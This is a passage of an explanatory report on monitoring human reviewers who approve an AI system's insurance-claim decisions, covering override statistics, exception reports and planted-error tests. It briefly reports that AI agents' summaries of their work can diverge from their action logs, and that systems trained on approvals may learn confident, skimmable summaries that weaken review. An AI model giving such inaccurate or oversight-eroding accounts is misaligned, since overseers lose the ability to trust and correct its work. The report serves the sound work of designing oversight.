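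In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors (27.8%). The researchers then showed them their results, and in the second round participants fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). Practice may account for some of the improvement, along with the feedback. Across tasks, the share of silent errors fixed ranged from 8% in the hardest to 75% in the easiest.

Most of the failures happened despite extra checking. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants went beyond the compulsory tests, for instance by running an example or asking the agent to check its own work. Only 35 attempts produced a result that exposed the error, and in five of those the participants did not realise what it meant. Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the error. Among those who missed a silent error and rated their confidence, 79% gave it four or five out of five. Time was more informative, with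 participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Closer checking after a failure may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. If that difference is real, a single success undid the effect of a failure, which is far faster than trust should return. But the 1-of-11 result comes from only six people, and two more fixes would have tripled the success rate.

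## Approval records and exception reports

Yu and colleagues could see when each GitHub reviewer responded to a pull request, but not how long the reviewer had spent reading it. An organisation that runs its own approval screen can record reading time directly, among other things. These records can show where to look for the cause when checking seems to have weakened, though they don't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

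### What to record for each approval

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary Playbook to accompany its AI Risk Management Framework and plans to update it after revising the framework. The Playbook's *Measure* section suggests that organisations keep audit logs, document how much oversight people give to an AI system's output, and keep statistics on overrides, complaints and response times. It leaves organisations to decide what a single approval record should contain. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* is more specific and says that an insurer should know which model version made a recommendation and what information the reviewer had.

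A useful record for the claims office would contain:

- What the reviewer saw: a copy of the recommendation and the supporting documents as they appeared at the time, because a link may later open a changed file.
- Time: when the reviewer opened the case, when they decided, and how long the case was the active window.
- Evidence: which documents they opened and what questions they asked.
- Decision: whether they approved, overrode or escalated, what they changed, and whether they later took an approval back.
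- Reason: why they decided as they did, in their own words.
- System version: the model, its instructions and the business rules in force.
- Outcome: any later complaint, appeal or corrected payment.

An AI agent's own account of its work isn't enough for the first item. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions, because the two can differ. If the reviewer saw only the summary, the office needs to keep both the summary and the logs.

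Reasons take the most time to collect. Asking for one only after an override may discourage overrides, so the office should ask after some approvals too. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend a justification field for high-stakes decisions. If a reason takes 30 seconds to write, reasons for all 200,000 decisions would take the claims office about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. Asking after a random one in 20 would take about 83 hours. Somebody also has to read the answers, because a reviewer who has stopped looking at claims can still paste in "consistent with policy" every time.

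Recording the system version takes little effort but is easy to forget. Without this record, nobody can tell whether overrides fell before or after an update. NIST suggests a separate database of system changes that gives the reason for each change and how staff made, tested and deployed it.

### Signs of weak review

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviewers spend longer on more complex work, whether disagreement declines, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these signs also has innocent explanations.

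Speed alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since the English mammogram readers sped up without detecting fewer cancers. Comparing times on easy and hard cases is more useful. A handler who takes 25 seconds over a broken window and 90 over a disputed flood claim is evidently responding to something in the file. One who takes 12 seconds over each may be approving claims without considering the file. The office should define "hard" by features of the claim, such as its value or the number of policy sections involved, before anyone looks at the times. It should also use medians, because a case left open over lunch can distort an average.

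Many long runs of approvals occur by chance. Suppose reviewers catch half the errors and never stop a correct recommendation, so they override one recommendation in 200. The chance that a reviewer approves the next 500 in a row, a full week's work, is about 8%. Runs of 1,000 would occur six or seven times a year across the ten reviewers. If the catch rate fell to 10%, there would be more than 70 such runs a year. A single long run is therefore weak evidence of review fatigue, but a large increase in the number of long runs is a good reason to investigate.

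A drop in comments may only reflect a rise in approvals, as with the GitHub reviewers. The office can avoid this problem by counting the questions reviewers ask or the documents they open before they approve. Even then, an experienced handler may need fewer documents to reach the same decision.

In a month with 17,000 decisions, at least a few should be too difficult or too important for one reviewer. If nobody escalates any of them, reviewers may be deciding these cases alone, may not know whom to ask, or may have learned that asking brings trouble. An escalation drill can show whether the escalation route works.

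The papers by Mitchell and colleagues and by Kasneci and Kasneci base their arguments on earlier research, and neither tests how well such signs predict missed errors. So an organisation would be unwise to discipline anyone because of these signs.

### What the override rate can and cannot show

Many managers see only the approval rate or the override rate. If reviewers never stop a correct recommendation, the override rate is

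override rate = AI's error rate × catch rate.

At the claims office's original catch rate of 50%, this gives 1,000 overrides a year. Suppose there are only 200 the following year. Very different situations could produce that number:

| | AI's error rate | Catch rate | Overrides | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers check less | 1% | 10% | 200 | 1,800 |
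| The AI improves | 0.2% | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| The AI gets worse and reviewers check much less | 2% | 5% | 200 | 3,800 |

The approval rate is 99.9% in each of the last three rows, while the number of missed errors varies nineteenfold. A manager who prefers to believe that the AI has improved will see no evidence against this in the approval rate. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a high share of unchanged approvals may reflect either a strong model or "ceremonial review".

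Real reviewers also stop some correct recommendations, so the full formula has a second term:

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate).

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the office's reviewers make 2,980 overrides in the first year, of which 1,980 are needless. A senior handler who spends four minutes rechecking each override would need about 200 hours a year to find the needless ones.

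The recheck is worth paying for because needless overrides help distinguish a more accurate AI from more reluctant reviewers. Almost all recommendations are correct whether the AI's error rate is 1% or 0.2%, so an improvement in its accuracy would leave the number of needless overrides close to 2,000. If justified and needless overrides both fall by four-fifths, the reviewers have probably become more reluctant to object, although clearer explanations from the AI could also prevent needless overrides. Override counts don't show how many errors reviewers miss, so the office needs planted errors or random review to measure that.

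### Override reporting in banks

Bank regulators have given more detailed advice on overrides than NIST has, but they wrote it mainly to find bad models. In their 2011 guidance on model risk (the risk of loss from decisions based on faulty or misused models), US regulators told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation [FDIC], 2024 copy). They said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the results, often meant the model needed revision. They gave no matching advice about a low rate, so a bank could follow the guidance on overrides while its staff approved everything.

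In April 2026, the regulators replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) no longer mentions overrides. It recommends in general terms that banks monitor models, compare their outputs with real outcomes, and keep documentation that helps them track exceptions. It sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. American banks must now largely decide for themselves how to report overrides of an AI agent.

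European rules are stricter for the models that banks use to rate borrowers. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, as quoted by the European Banking Authority, requires banks to document each override and who was responsible for it. Banks must also analyse how the overridden cases performed, including those overridden by any particular person. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* reproduces guidelines under which banks should also compare the model's performance before and after overrides, to see whether human judgement improved it.

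At the claims office, 2,000 of the AI's recommendations are wrong before review. Reviewers catch half of these errors, leaving 1,000, but if every needless override ends in a wrong decision, they also add 1,980 new ones. The total would then rise to 2,980. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors reviewers catch are serious denials of cover and the ones they introduce are short delays, but the office would need to check this.

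Analyzing overridden cases can show whether reviewers object for good reasons, but not which errors tired or inattentive reviewers miss, because those errors are all among the approved cases.

### Setting up exception reports

An exception report lists events and patterns that need a decision from somebody with authority. In the claims office, the events could include any escalation, near miss, override of a large claim or change to the AI system. The patterns could include a sharp change in overrides, in reading time on complex claims, or in the number of cases per reviewer. Insurance Thought Leadership illustrates why the number of cases per reviewer matters with an insurer whose AI goes from 1,000 recommendations a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size.

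Its list of triggers for closer scrutiny includes changes to the model or its data, complaints, new products and a spike in overrides, but not a fall in overrides, which review fatigue would produce. The claims office therefore needs lower limits as well as upper ones.

A limit should allow for chance variation. In a month of 17 working days, the office handles 17,000 recommendations, and at a 50% catch rate its reviewers make about 85 justified overrides. If the errors occur independently, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 9 (the square root of 85). A trigger set three standard deviations from the average would go off below 58 or above 112, and rarely by chance. Errors in real claims often cluster, for example after a storm, so the office should widen the limits if its past figures vary more than this.

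Limits for individual reviewers work less well. One reviewer makes about 8.5 justified overrides a month, and will make two or fewer by chance in about 1% of months. An alert set at two or fewer would therefore produce roughly one false alarm a year across the ten reviewers. In the first month, it would have about a 75% chance of detecting a drop in a reviewer's catch rate to 10%, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a drop to 25%.

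The number of false alerts also depends on the number of checks. If the office tracks six measures for ten reviewers every month, it makes 720 comparisons a year. With limits that would be crossed by chance 5% of the time, it would get 36 false alerts a year, and whoever received them would soon develop alert fatigue. With limits crossed by chance 1% of the time, it would get about seven.

The research offers no standard thresholds. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and on the center's review of 87 papers. It describes best practice as "nascent" and lists how often to monitor as an open question. Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance, including on how to monitor incidents.

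*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of oversight, which the claims office can use to decide who should receive each report. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or managers look at many cases together and change the system or the work. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A suspected fault in today's recommendations should go to the team leader, who can pause that type of claim. A fall in overrides should go to the head of claims and the person responsible for the AI system, because either the reviewers or the AI may have changed. The compliance officer should receive anything that may have led to unlawful denials, and a list of unresolved earlier exceptions.

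Response deadlines should reflect how quickly errors build up. The AI makes about ten errors a day. If reviewers' catch rate falls from 50% to 10%, nine of those errors get through instead of five, so each day's delay in responding lets through about four more. If a faulty update raised the AI's error rate to 10%, about 90 errors a day would get past reviewers with a 10% catch rate. It would be reasonable to respond to a suspected system fault within the hour, to a change in reviewing within five working days, and to slower trends at the monthly meeting. NIST also recommends setting thresholds in advance for bypassing or deactivating a system, so that the team leader doesn't have to argue about them while the errors continue.

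### A sample monthly report

The claims office's report for one month might contain these figures. "Usual" means the average for the first three months, when a separate check put the catch rate at about 50%.

| Measure | Usual | This month | Trigger | Triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 17,000 | 17,000 | Above 19,000 | No |
| Justified overrides | 85 | 41 | Below 58 or above 112 | Yes |
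| Needless overrides | 168 | 60 | Below 130 or above 206 | Yes |
| Median time, simple claims | 25 seconds | 12 seconds | None on its own | – |
| Median time, complex claims | 90 seconds | 15 seconds | Less than twice the time for simple claims | Yes |
| Complex claims where the reviewer opened the policy | 70% | 31% | Below 50% | Yes |
| Escalations | 15 | 2 | Below 4 or above 26 | Yes |
| Near-miss reports | 6 | 5 | None in the month, or above 13 | No |
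| Upheld complaints about approved claims | 8 | 9 | Above 16 | No |
| Changes to the AI system | 0 | 1, on the 4th | Any | Yes |

The update on the 4th could explain the fall in overrides. If the AI has improved and reviewers still catch half of its errors, it made 82 errors this month and reviewers missed 41. If it still makes errors in 1% of cases, it made 170 and reviewers missed 129. The fall in needless overrides and the short reading times on complex claims suggest that the reviewers have changed, although a better on-screen explanation could have contributed to both.

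The steady number of complaints is not very reassuring, because claimants may take months to complain and people who are overpaid seldom complain.

Below the figures, the report should name a person, a deadline and a decision for each trigger. In this case, the head of claims might have until Friday to compare reading times before and after the 4th. If reviewers were already rushing in the last days of the previous month, the update can't have started the rushing. The person responsible for the AI system would find out what the update changed. The head of claims would also order a direct test of the catch rate, because the number of errors getting through can't be determined from the overrides.

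### Reporting near misses without blame

A near miss is an error that somebody stopped or corrected before it did harm. For example, a handler approves the denial of a flood claim, realises an hour later that the exclusion clause doesn't apply, and stops the letter before it goes out. Often only the person who made the mistake knows about it, and they have good reason not to report it if the report will appear in their next appraisal.

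The claims office can remove some of these reasons. Reviewers should be able to send a report of a few lines, including about their own approvals, to someone other than their manager. The office should promise not to use these reports in appraisals or pay decisions, except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing, which it should define narrowly in advance. It should also tell reviewers what happened after they reported, because people stop reporting when they hear nothing back.

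NIST suggests a database of errors, near misses and incidents that records the date, the number of reports, the severity and the response. It also suggests documenting how people found each error. If claimants discover most of the errors in a category, the reviewers are evidently missing them. An undo button on the approval screen can help record some near misses automatically, since a reviewer who reverses an approval within a few minutes has usually just noticed a mistake.

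A low number of reports is as ambiguous as a low number of overrides. Kasneci and Kasneci include the near-miss reporting rate among their measures of whether an organisation can still correct its errors, but the rate depends on how many near misses occur and how willing people are to admit them. If a manager sets a target for fewer near misses, people will probably report fewer of them.

### Surveillance, gaming and unread reports

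Recording how long people look at a screen and which files they open is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. They leave open how to weigh that risk against the benefits.

The office can reduce the risk by collecting data only from the approval screen, showing reviewers their own figures, reporting to managers mainly at team level, and deleting the detailed timings after a fixed period. Ranking reviewers on their overrides would be of little use, because a reviewer who catches half of the errors makes about 100 justified overrides a year, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 80 to 120. Full anonymity isn't possible everywhere, since the European rules on credit ratings require banks to analyse overrides person by person. The records can also help the reviewers. If a team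 has 20 seconds for each complex claim, the records can be used as evidence in a request for more staff or for the minimum review time that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend for safety-critical decisions.

Reviewers may also learn to meet whatever the office measures. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to make it look good. A minimum reading time encourages reviewers to leave the window open while they do something else. A quota for overrides is worse, because they can meet it by rejecting recommendations at random. The senior handler's rechecks would expose this, so the office should always report the share of overrides that were justified alongside the total. It should also keep these measures out of bonuses and drop any volume targets that reward quick approval. A reviewer determined to cheat could still open every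 document without reading it, and the records would not show this.

The AI system may also adapt to the approval record. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who treat approvals as evidence of success may train systems to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review less likely. They suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. The claims office can at least tell its supplier which approvals someone has independently checked and ask it not to train on the rest.

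Finally, managers may stop reading the exception reports, for many of the same reasons reviewers stop reading claims. A manager who opens the report each month, sees nothing alarming and clicks "acknowledged" has made a low-friction approval. It helps to keep the report short, limit false alerts and require a written decision before anyone can close an exception. The office should count how many exceptions led to a change. If 20 in a row led to none, either the thresholds are too sensitive or the recipients lack the authority to change anything. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for oversight without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. The office should also record who changes a threshold and why, because raising it is the easiest way to suppress unwelcome alerts.

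## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that an organisation puts into the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. The organisation knows which items are wrong, so it can count misses as well as catches, which it can't do from override records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting such errors, which they call "canaries", in the output of AI agents. They cite research on airport security, where the practice dates to the 1990s.

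### Threat image projection at airports

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so their ordinary work doesn't show how many they would miss. Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports do this to 1% to 4% of bags.

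A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was projected. If it was, the picture disappears and the screener inspects the same bag again, because it could still contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Screeners also find out about their misses. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that appears when a screener hasn't reported a projected threat within a set time.

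The system records every catch and miss, and the airport calculates each screener's catch rate. EU rules require more training for screeners who score below a threshold. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that at many airports these screeners must also pass a test in reading X-ray images before they return to work. Some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

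Airports also hope that the projected threats will improve detection. The projections give screeners more to find, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, and they provide feedback that the job otherwise lacks.

A test planned in the 1990s closely resembled the approval of AI decisions. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) sets out a trial for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a scanner that searched for explosives by itself. The scanner cleared any bag in which it found nothing, and a human operator decided whether each alarm was real. The plan contains no results. This kind of testing has a gap, because the operator never saw the bags that the scanner wrongly cleared. A claims office that let its AI settle small claims without review would have the same gap.

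### How many tests a score needs

Buser and colleagues analysed four years of data from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 projected threats and 728 screeners. The airport aimed to project a threat onto 2.9% of cabin bags, and the average screener saw 345 of them every six months.

A screener's score depends partly on luck, since some projected threats are much easier to spot than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

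reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores.

A reliability of 0 means that the scores differ only by chance, and 1 means that none of the difference is due to chance. Buser and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each screener's tests into two random halves and measuring how well the scores on one half matched the scores on the other. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

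Longer tests are more reliable, because good and bad luck even out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is. The formula matched the airport's data closely. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average catch rate was below 90%.

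Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they advise at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. To find the number of tests this takes, rearrange the formula:

k = target × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − target)).

If 100 tests give 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes k = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.71 times as many tests, which is 171. Reaching 0.9 takes 3.86 times as many, or 386.

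At the airport, the number of tests needed to score a screener reliably rose over time. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 tests in the first six months of the study and 189 in the last six. In those last six months, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 tests, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer than that. If the airport had used those six-month scores to decide whom to retrain, it would have had too little data on most of the screeners.

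The average catch rate had risen towards its maximum, so the screeners differed less and the tests were less able to tell them apart. The scores had not become noisier. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the pictures, since the airport may have replaced as few as a tenth of them each year. The data can't separate these explanations.

The figure of 100 tests therefore doesn't automatically apply elsewhere. In the claims office, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 50% will usually catch between 40 and 60 of 100 planted errors, because chance alone produces a standard deviation of five points. For 100 tests to give a reliability of 0.7, the reviewers' true catch rates would need a standard deviation of about 7.6 points. If that standard deviation were only four points, the reliability would be 0.39, and reaching 0.7 would take about 365 tests. The office should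 calculate the reliability of its own scores once it has half a year of results.

### Covert tests with real objects

A reliable score can still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting fake images. Airports can check this with covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited objects through security. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on projected threats with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests at the same airport. Screeners found 79% of the objects in the covert tests.

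Screeners who did better on projected threats also found more of the real objects. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, after adjustment for the type of object, the machine and the difficulty. If a screener with the lower score found 79% of the objects, one with the higher score would find about 85%.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of test measure something in common. However, the researchers averaged each screener's results from six months before and after each covert test, so the scores weren't strictly predictive. The screeners had also seen more than 1,000 projected threats each on average, so the finding may not hold for scores based on 100. An earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

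Another problem is that both kinds of test contain only threats. The researchers had no usable false-alarm rate, because the airport's count of rejected bags included those with too much liquid or a laptop left inside. A screener who stopped more bags of every kind would have scored higher on both tests without being any better at telling threats from harmless objects.

Screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real objects, so catching 90% of planted items doesn't mean catching 90% of real ones. A fall in the score on planted items over time would still be informative.

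The claims office could run its own covert tests by submitting invented claims through the normal channels, each with a forged invoice or a misleading photograph. This would test the intake staff, the AI and the reviewers together. Twenty such claims a year are too few to measure a catch rate precisely, but if reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and only eight of the 20 invented claims, the planted errors are probably too easy or too recognisable.

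### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Researchers have also planted errors in AI output to study the people who review it, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The radiology review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which a system gave mammogram readers deliberately wrong suggestions in some cases. Accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

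*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used a design that an office could copy. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's findings and once without. In some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless blood vessel as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with its false finding. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readers, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

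Because the readers saw the same scans with and without the AI, the difficulty of the scans can't explain the difference. The claims office could give half its reviewers a prepared claim with a wrong recommendation, and the other half the same claim with no recommendation. If 80% of the reviewers without a recommendation decide correctly and only 50% of those with one do, the recommendation has misled about 30% of the reviewers who saw it. If both groups do badly, the reviewers probably need to learn more about that kind of claim.

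These were single experiments that compared groups or conditions. A testing programme would follow the same reviewers for months, and the airport research is still the best guide for that.

### Choosing the errors

Real past failures are the best source of planted errors, because they contain the mistakes the AI system makes, in its own wording. The claims office's overrides supply about 1,000 of them a year. But reviewers caught all of these errors, so a test made only from them would be too easy. The office should add errors found through complaints, appeals, corrected payments or a second check of approved claims.

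The mix of planted errors also affects the result. Suppose 80% of the AI's real errors are wrong amounts, of which reviewers catch 60%, and 20% are misread exclusion clauses, of which they catch 10%. Their overall catch rate is then 50%. If the office plants equal numbers of each kind, they will catch only 35% of the planted errors. The office may have good reasons to plant more of the rare, serious kind, but it should then report the catch rate for each kind separately and weight the rates by how common each kind is among the AI's real errors.

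Errors of omission deserve special attention. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems that review research. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may miss different errors, but a missing fact is also hard for them to notice on an approval screen. The claims office could plant a recommendation that leaves out a doctor's letter or an earlier claim for the same damage.

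The test can't distinguish between reviewers if they all catch nearly every planted error, or hardly any. Buser and colleagues recommend that airports replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. The claims office can do the same, though it might keep a few easy but very serious errors because it would want to know if a reviewer missed one. It should draw each month's items at random from one large pool. Otherwise, a month with harder items could look like a month of careless review.

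The pool of planted errors has to be large, because each claims reviewer would see 200 a year and reviewers talk to one another. A pool of 50 would soon become familiar to everyone. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every object from four angles.

### Including correct items

Reviewers could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the office also needs to know how often they reject correct recommendations. A senior handler can recheck overrides to find the false-alarm rate for ordinary claims. The office can also plant correct items that match the planted errors, to test whether reviewers can tell the two apart. For example, the office might plant one flood claim that the AI wrongly denied and a similar one that it rightly denied.

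Suppose reviewers at first stop 50% of the planted errors and 10% of the matched correct items, and a few months later stop 70% and 25%. They catch many more errors, but only because they have become more suspicious in general. Their d′, which measures how well they tell good items from bad, has gone from about 1.3 to 1.2.

Airports can also plant images of harmless bags if they prepare the whole image in advance instead of adding a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI systems that review scientific papers, used 45 copies with planted errors and 15 clean ones in each set so that the researchers could count false alarms.

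The same study used three AI models from different companies to judge whether each review had really found the planted error, and took the majority verdict. The claims office also needs a rule for what counts as a catch, because a reviewer may reject a wrong denial over a misspelled name without noticing the misread clause. Such a rejection shouldn't count. The reviewer's written reason will usually show whether they found the planted error.

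### Keeping test items harmless

Approving a test item must not pay, deny or change anything, just as Anthropic's planted command could do no damage. The claims office could put a wrong recommendation on a live claim or prepare a complete test case.

An altered live claim looks real because most of it is real. After the reviewer decides, the system must withdraw the false recommendation, show the genuine one and ask for a new decision, as the airport screener inspects the bag again. But a software fault could harm a real claimant. At one planted error per 100 decisions, reviewers would see 2,000 planted errors a year and, if they caught half, approve about 1,000. If the software failed to block one in 1,000 of those approvals, the office would wrongly settle or deny about one real claim a year.

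Prepared cases with invented claimants avoid most of this risk, and the office can check them for mistakes beforehand. They need matching entries in every system a reviewer might consult, since a policy number with no record would reveal the test. If the office adapts old claims, it should remove the original claimants' personal details.

Whichever method it uses, the office should:

- mark test items in a part of the system that reviewers can't see, and have the payment and letter systems refuse anything with that mark
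- check each evening that every test item sent out has come back without a payment or a letter
- leave test items out of the ordinary statistics, because the 85 or so that reviewers stop in a month would double the number of justified overrides
- exclude them from any data used to train the AI, which could otherwise learn from approved mistakes.

### Timing and feedback

If every reviewer gets exactly one planted error a day, anyone who finds it early can relax until the next day. Cormier and Fobes expected a variable schedule to work much better than a fixed one. The simplest variable schedule gives each item in the queue a 1% chance of being a planted error. As with the AI's real errors, a reviewer will then see none on more than a third of days, and two or more on about 26% of days. Finding one doesn't help the reviewer predict when the next will come.

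Random timing also lets the office check for tiredness by comparing catch rates at different hours of the day. Over a year, the team would see about 250 planted errors in each hour of an eight-hour day, enough to estimate each hour's catch rate to within about six percentage points.

After a miss, the reviewer should immediately see what was wrong and where the evidence was. It is also worth asking whether they noticed the error, because the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that some reviewers may let an error pass when rejecting it takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A new approval screen may therefore change reviewers' scores even if their attention hasn't changed.

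Too much feedback may do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and more so in experiments that gave feedback after every item, probably because nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The researchers found signs that small studies with striking results were overrepresented, so the effects may be smaller than they appear.

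Displaying "correct" after every sound approval could make reviewers less willing to object. It would be better to give immediate feedback on the planted errors and report results on correct items in a monthly summary. When a reviewer stops an item that isn't a test, the message shouldn't imply that the item is safe. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them they haven't found a projected threat. The claims reviewer should see something like "This is a real claim. Please continue with your objection."

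### What the results can say about a team and a person

If one in every 100 decisions contains a planted error, each claims reviewer sees about one planted error a day and the team sees ten. The table uses the airport's figures for reliability, and the margin of error is calculated for a catch rate of 50%.

| Planted errors | Time for one reviewer | Reliability of individual scores | Time for the team | Margin of error |
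|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 working days | 0.7 | 10 working days | ±10 points |
| 171 | 171 working days | 0.8 | 17 working days | ±7.5 points |
| 386 | 386 working days | 0.9 | 39 working days | ±5 points |

Team results are good for detecting change. If the team's catch rate drops from 50% to 10%, two days of tests will probably reveal it. The team sees 20 planted errors in that time and would catch four or fewer about 96% of the time at a 10% catch rate, but less than 1% of the time at 50%. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% with reasonable confidence takes about 150 tests, or three weeks for the team and three-quarters of a working year for an individual. The team's results can also show which kinds of error people miss, whether a new screen has helped and whether review has weakened since an update.

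Results for individual reviewers take longer to collect and are easy to misread. Even if all ten reviewers had a true catch rate of 50%, after 100 tests each the lowest score would typically be about 42% and the highest about 58%. A manager who saw those scores in a ranking might send the lowest scorer for retraining and ask the highest scorer to train others, even though the difference between them was due to chance.

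Judging an individual reviewer against a threshold therefore requires enough tests. Suppose the office offers retraining to anyone who catches fewer than 40% of the planted errors. After 100 tests, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 50% has about a 2% chance of falling below the threshold by bad luck, while one whose true rate is 35% has about an 83% chance of falling below it. If the office instead applied the threshold to each month's 17 tests, the 50% reviewer would fall below it about one month in six. With ten such reviewers, the office would wrongly select one or two for retraining in a typical month.

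Short individual records still have some use. A reviewer who misses ten planted errors in a row almost certainly has a problem, because someone who catches 50% of errors would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 sets of ten. A single miss should lead only to feedback.

How often to test depends on how much delay the office can accept. If it planted one error per 1,000 decisions, the team would need 20 working days to see 20 planted errors. If the catch rate then fell from 50% to 10%, the team would miss four more errors a day, or around 80 before the office noticed, compared with eight at the higher frequency. At two minutes per test, the team would spend about 67 hours a year on tests at the higher frequency and about seven at the lower one. The office could also test more often for a few weeks after an update to the AI.

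### Tests that reviewers recognise

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats from their own airport. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag.

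These flaws had little effect on the overall catch rate in a later experiment with 83 screeners. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that a threat lying at an odd angle to its surroundings was about 6.5 percentage points easier to detect. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so it raised the overall catch rate by roughly one point. Threats that seemed to pass through another object were no easier to detect than others.

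The choice of bags had a much larger effect. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out simple, uncluttered ones, the catch rate was about ten points lower. So the claims office should worry at least as much about easy test cases as about fake-looking ones. It can learn little about how reviewers handle a disputed flood claim with 40 pages of documents by planting a wrong amount in a one-page claim for a broken window.

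Planted claims files can contain clues that X-ray images don't. A file may have an old date, a reference number from the wrong series or the writing style of an earlier version of the AI. To check for such clues, the office could give each reviewer 50 test items and 50 real ones and ask them to guess which are which. A reviewer guessing at random would get about 50 right, so one who gets more than 60 right has probably found a clue. The office should repeat the check after each update, when old items are most likely to stand out.

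Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A team may do very well on wrong amounts and misread exclusions while missing a new kind of error every day. The office can widen the range by borrowing cases from other insurers and asking people outside the team to invent errors, but some kinds may still be left out.

### Keeping the staff's trust

Reviewers may well resent an employer who tries to trick them. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the airport was monitoring them with projected threats. Keeping the whole programme secret seems unfair, and also impractical because the first feedback message would reveal it. The claims office should tell reviewers that it plants errors, why, who sees the results and how many tests it requires before it draws conclusions about anyone. It needs to keep only the timing and content of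 the tests secret.

Test items should count towards a reviewer's workload, so that nobody falls behind on a target because of them. Testing managers would also help. If the head of claims occasionally spends a day in the review queue and shares the result, the planted errors will look less like a trap for junior staff.

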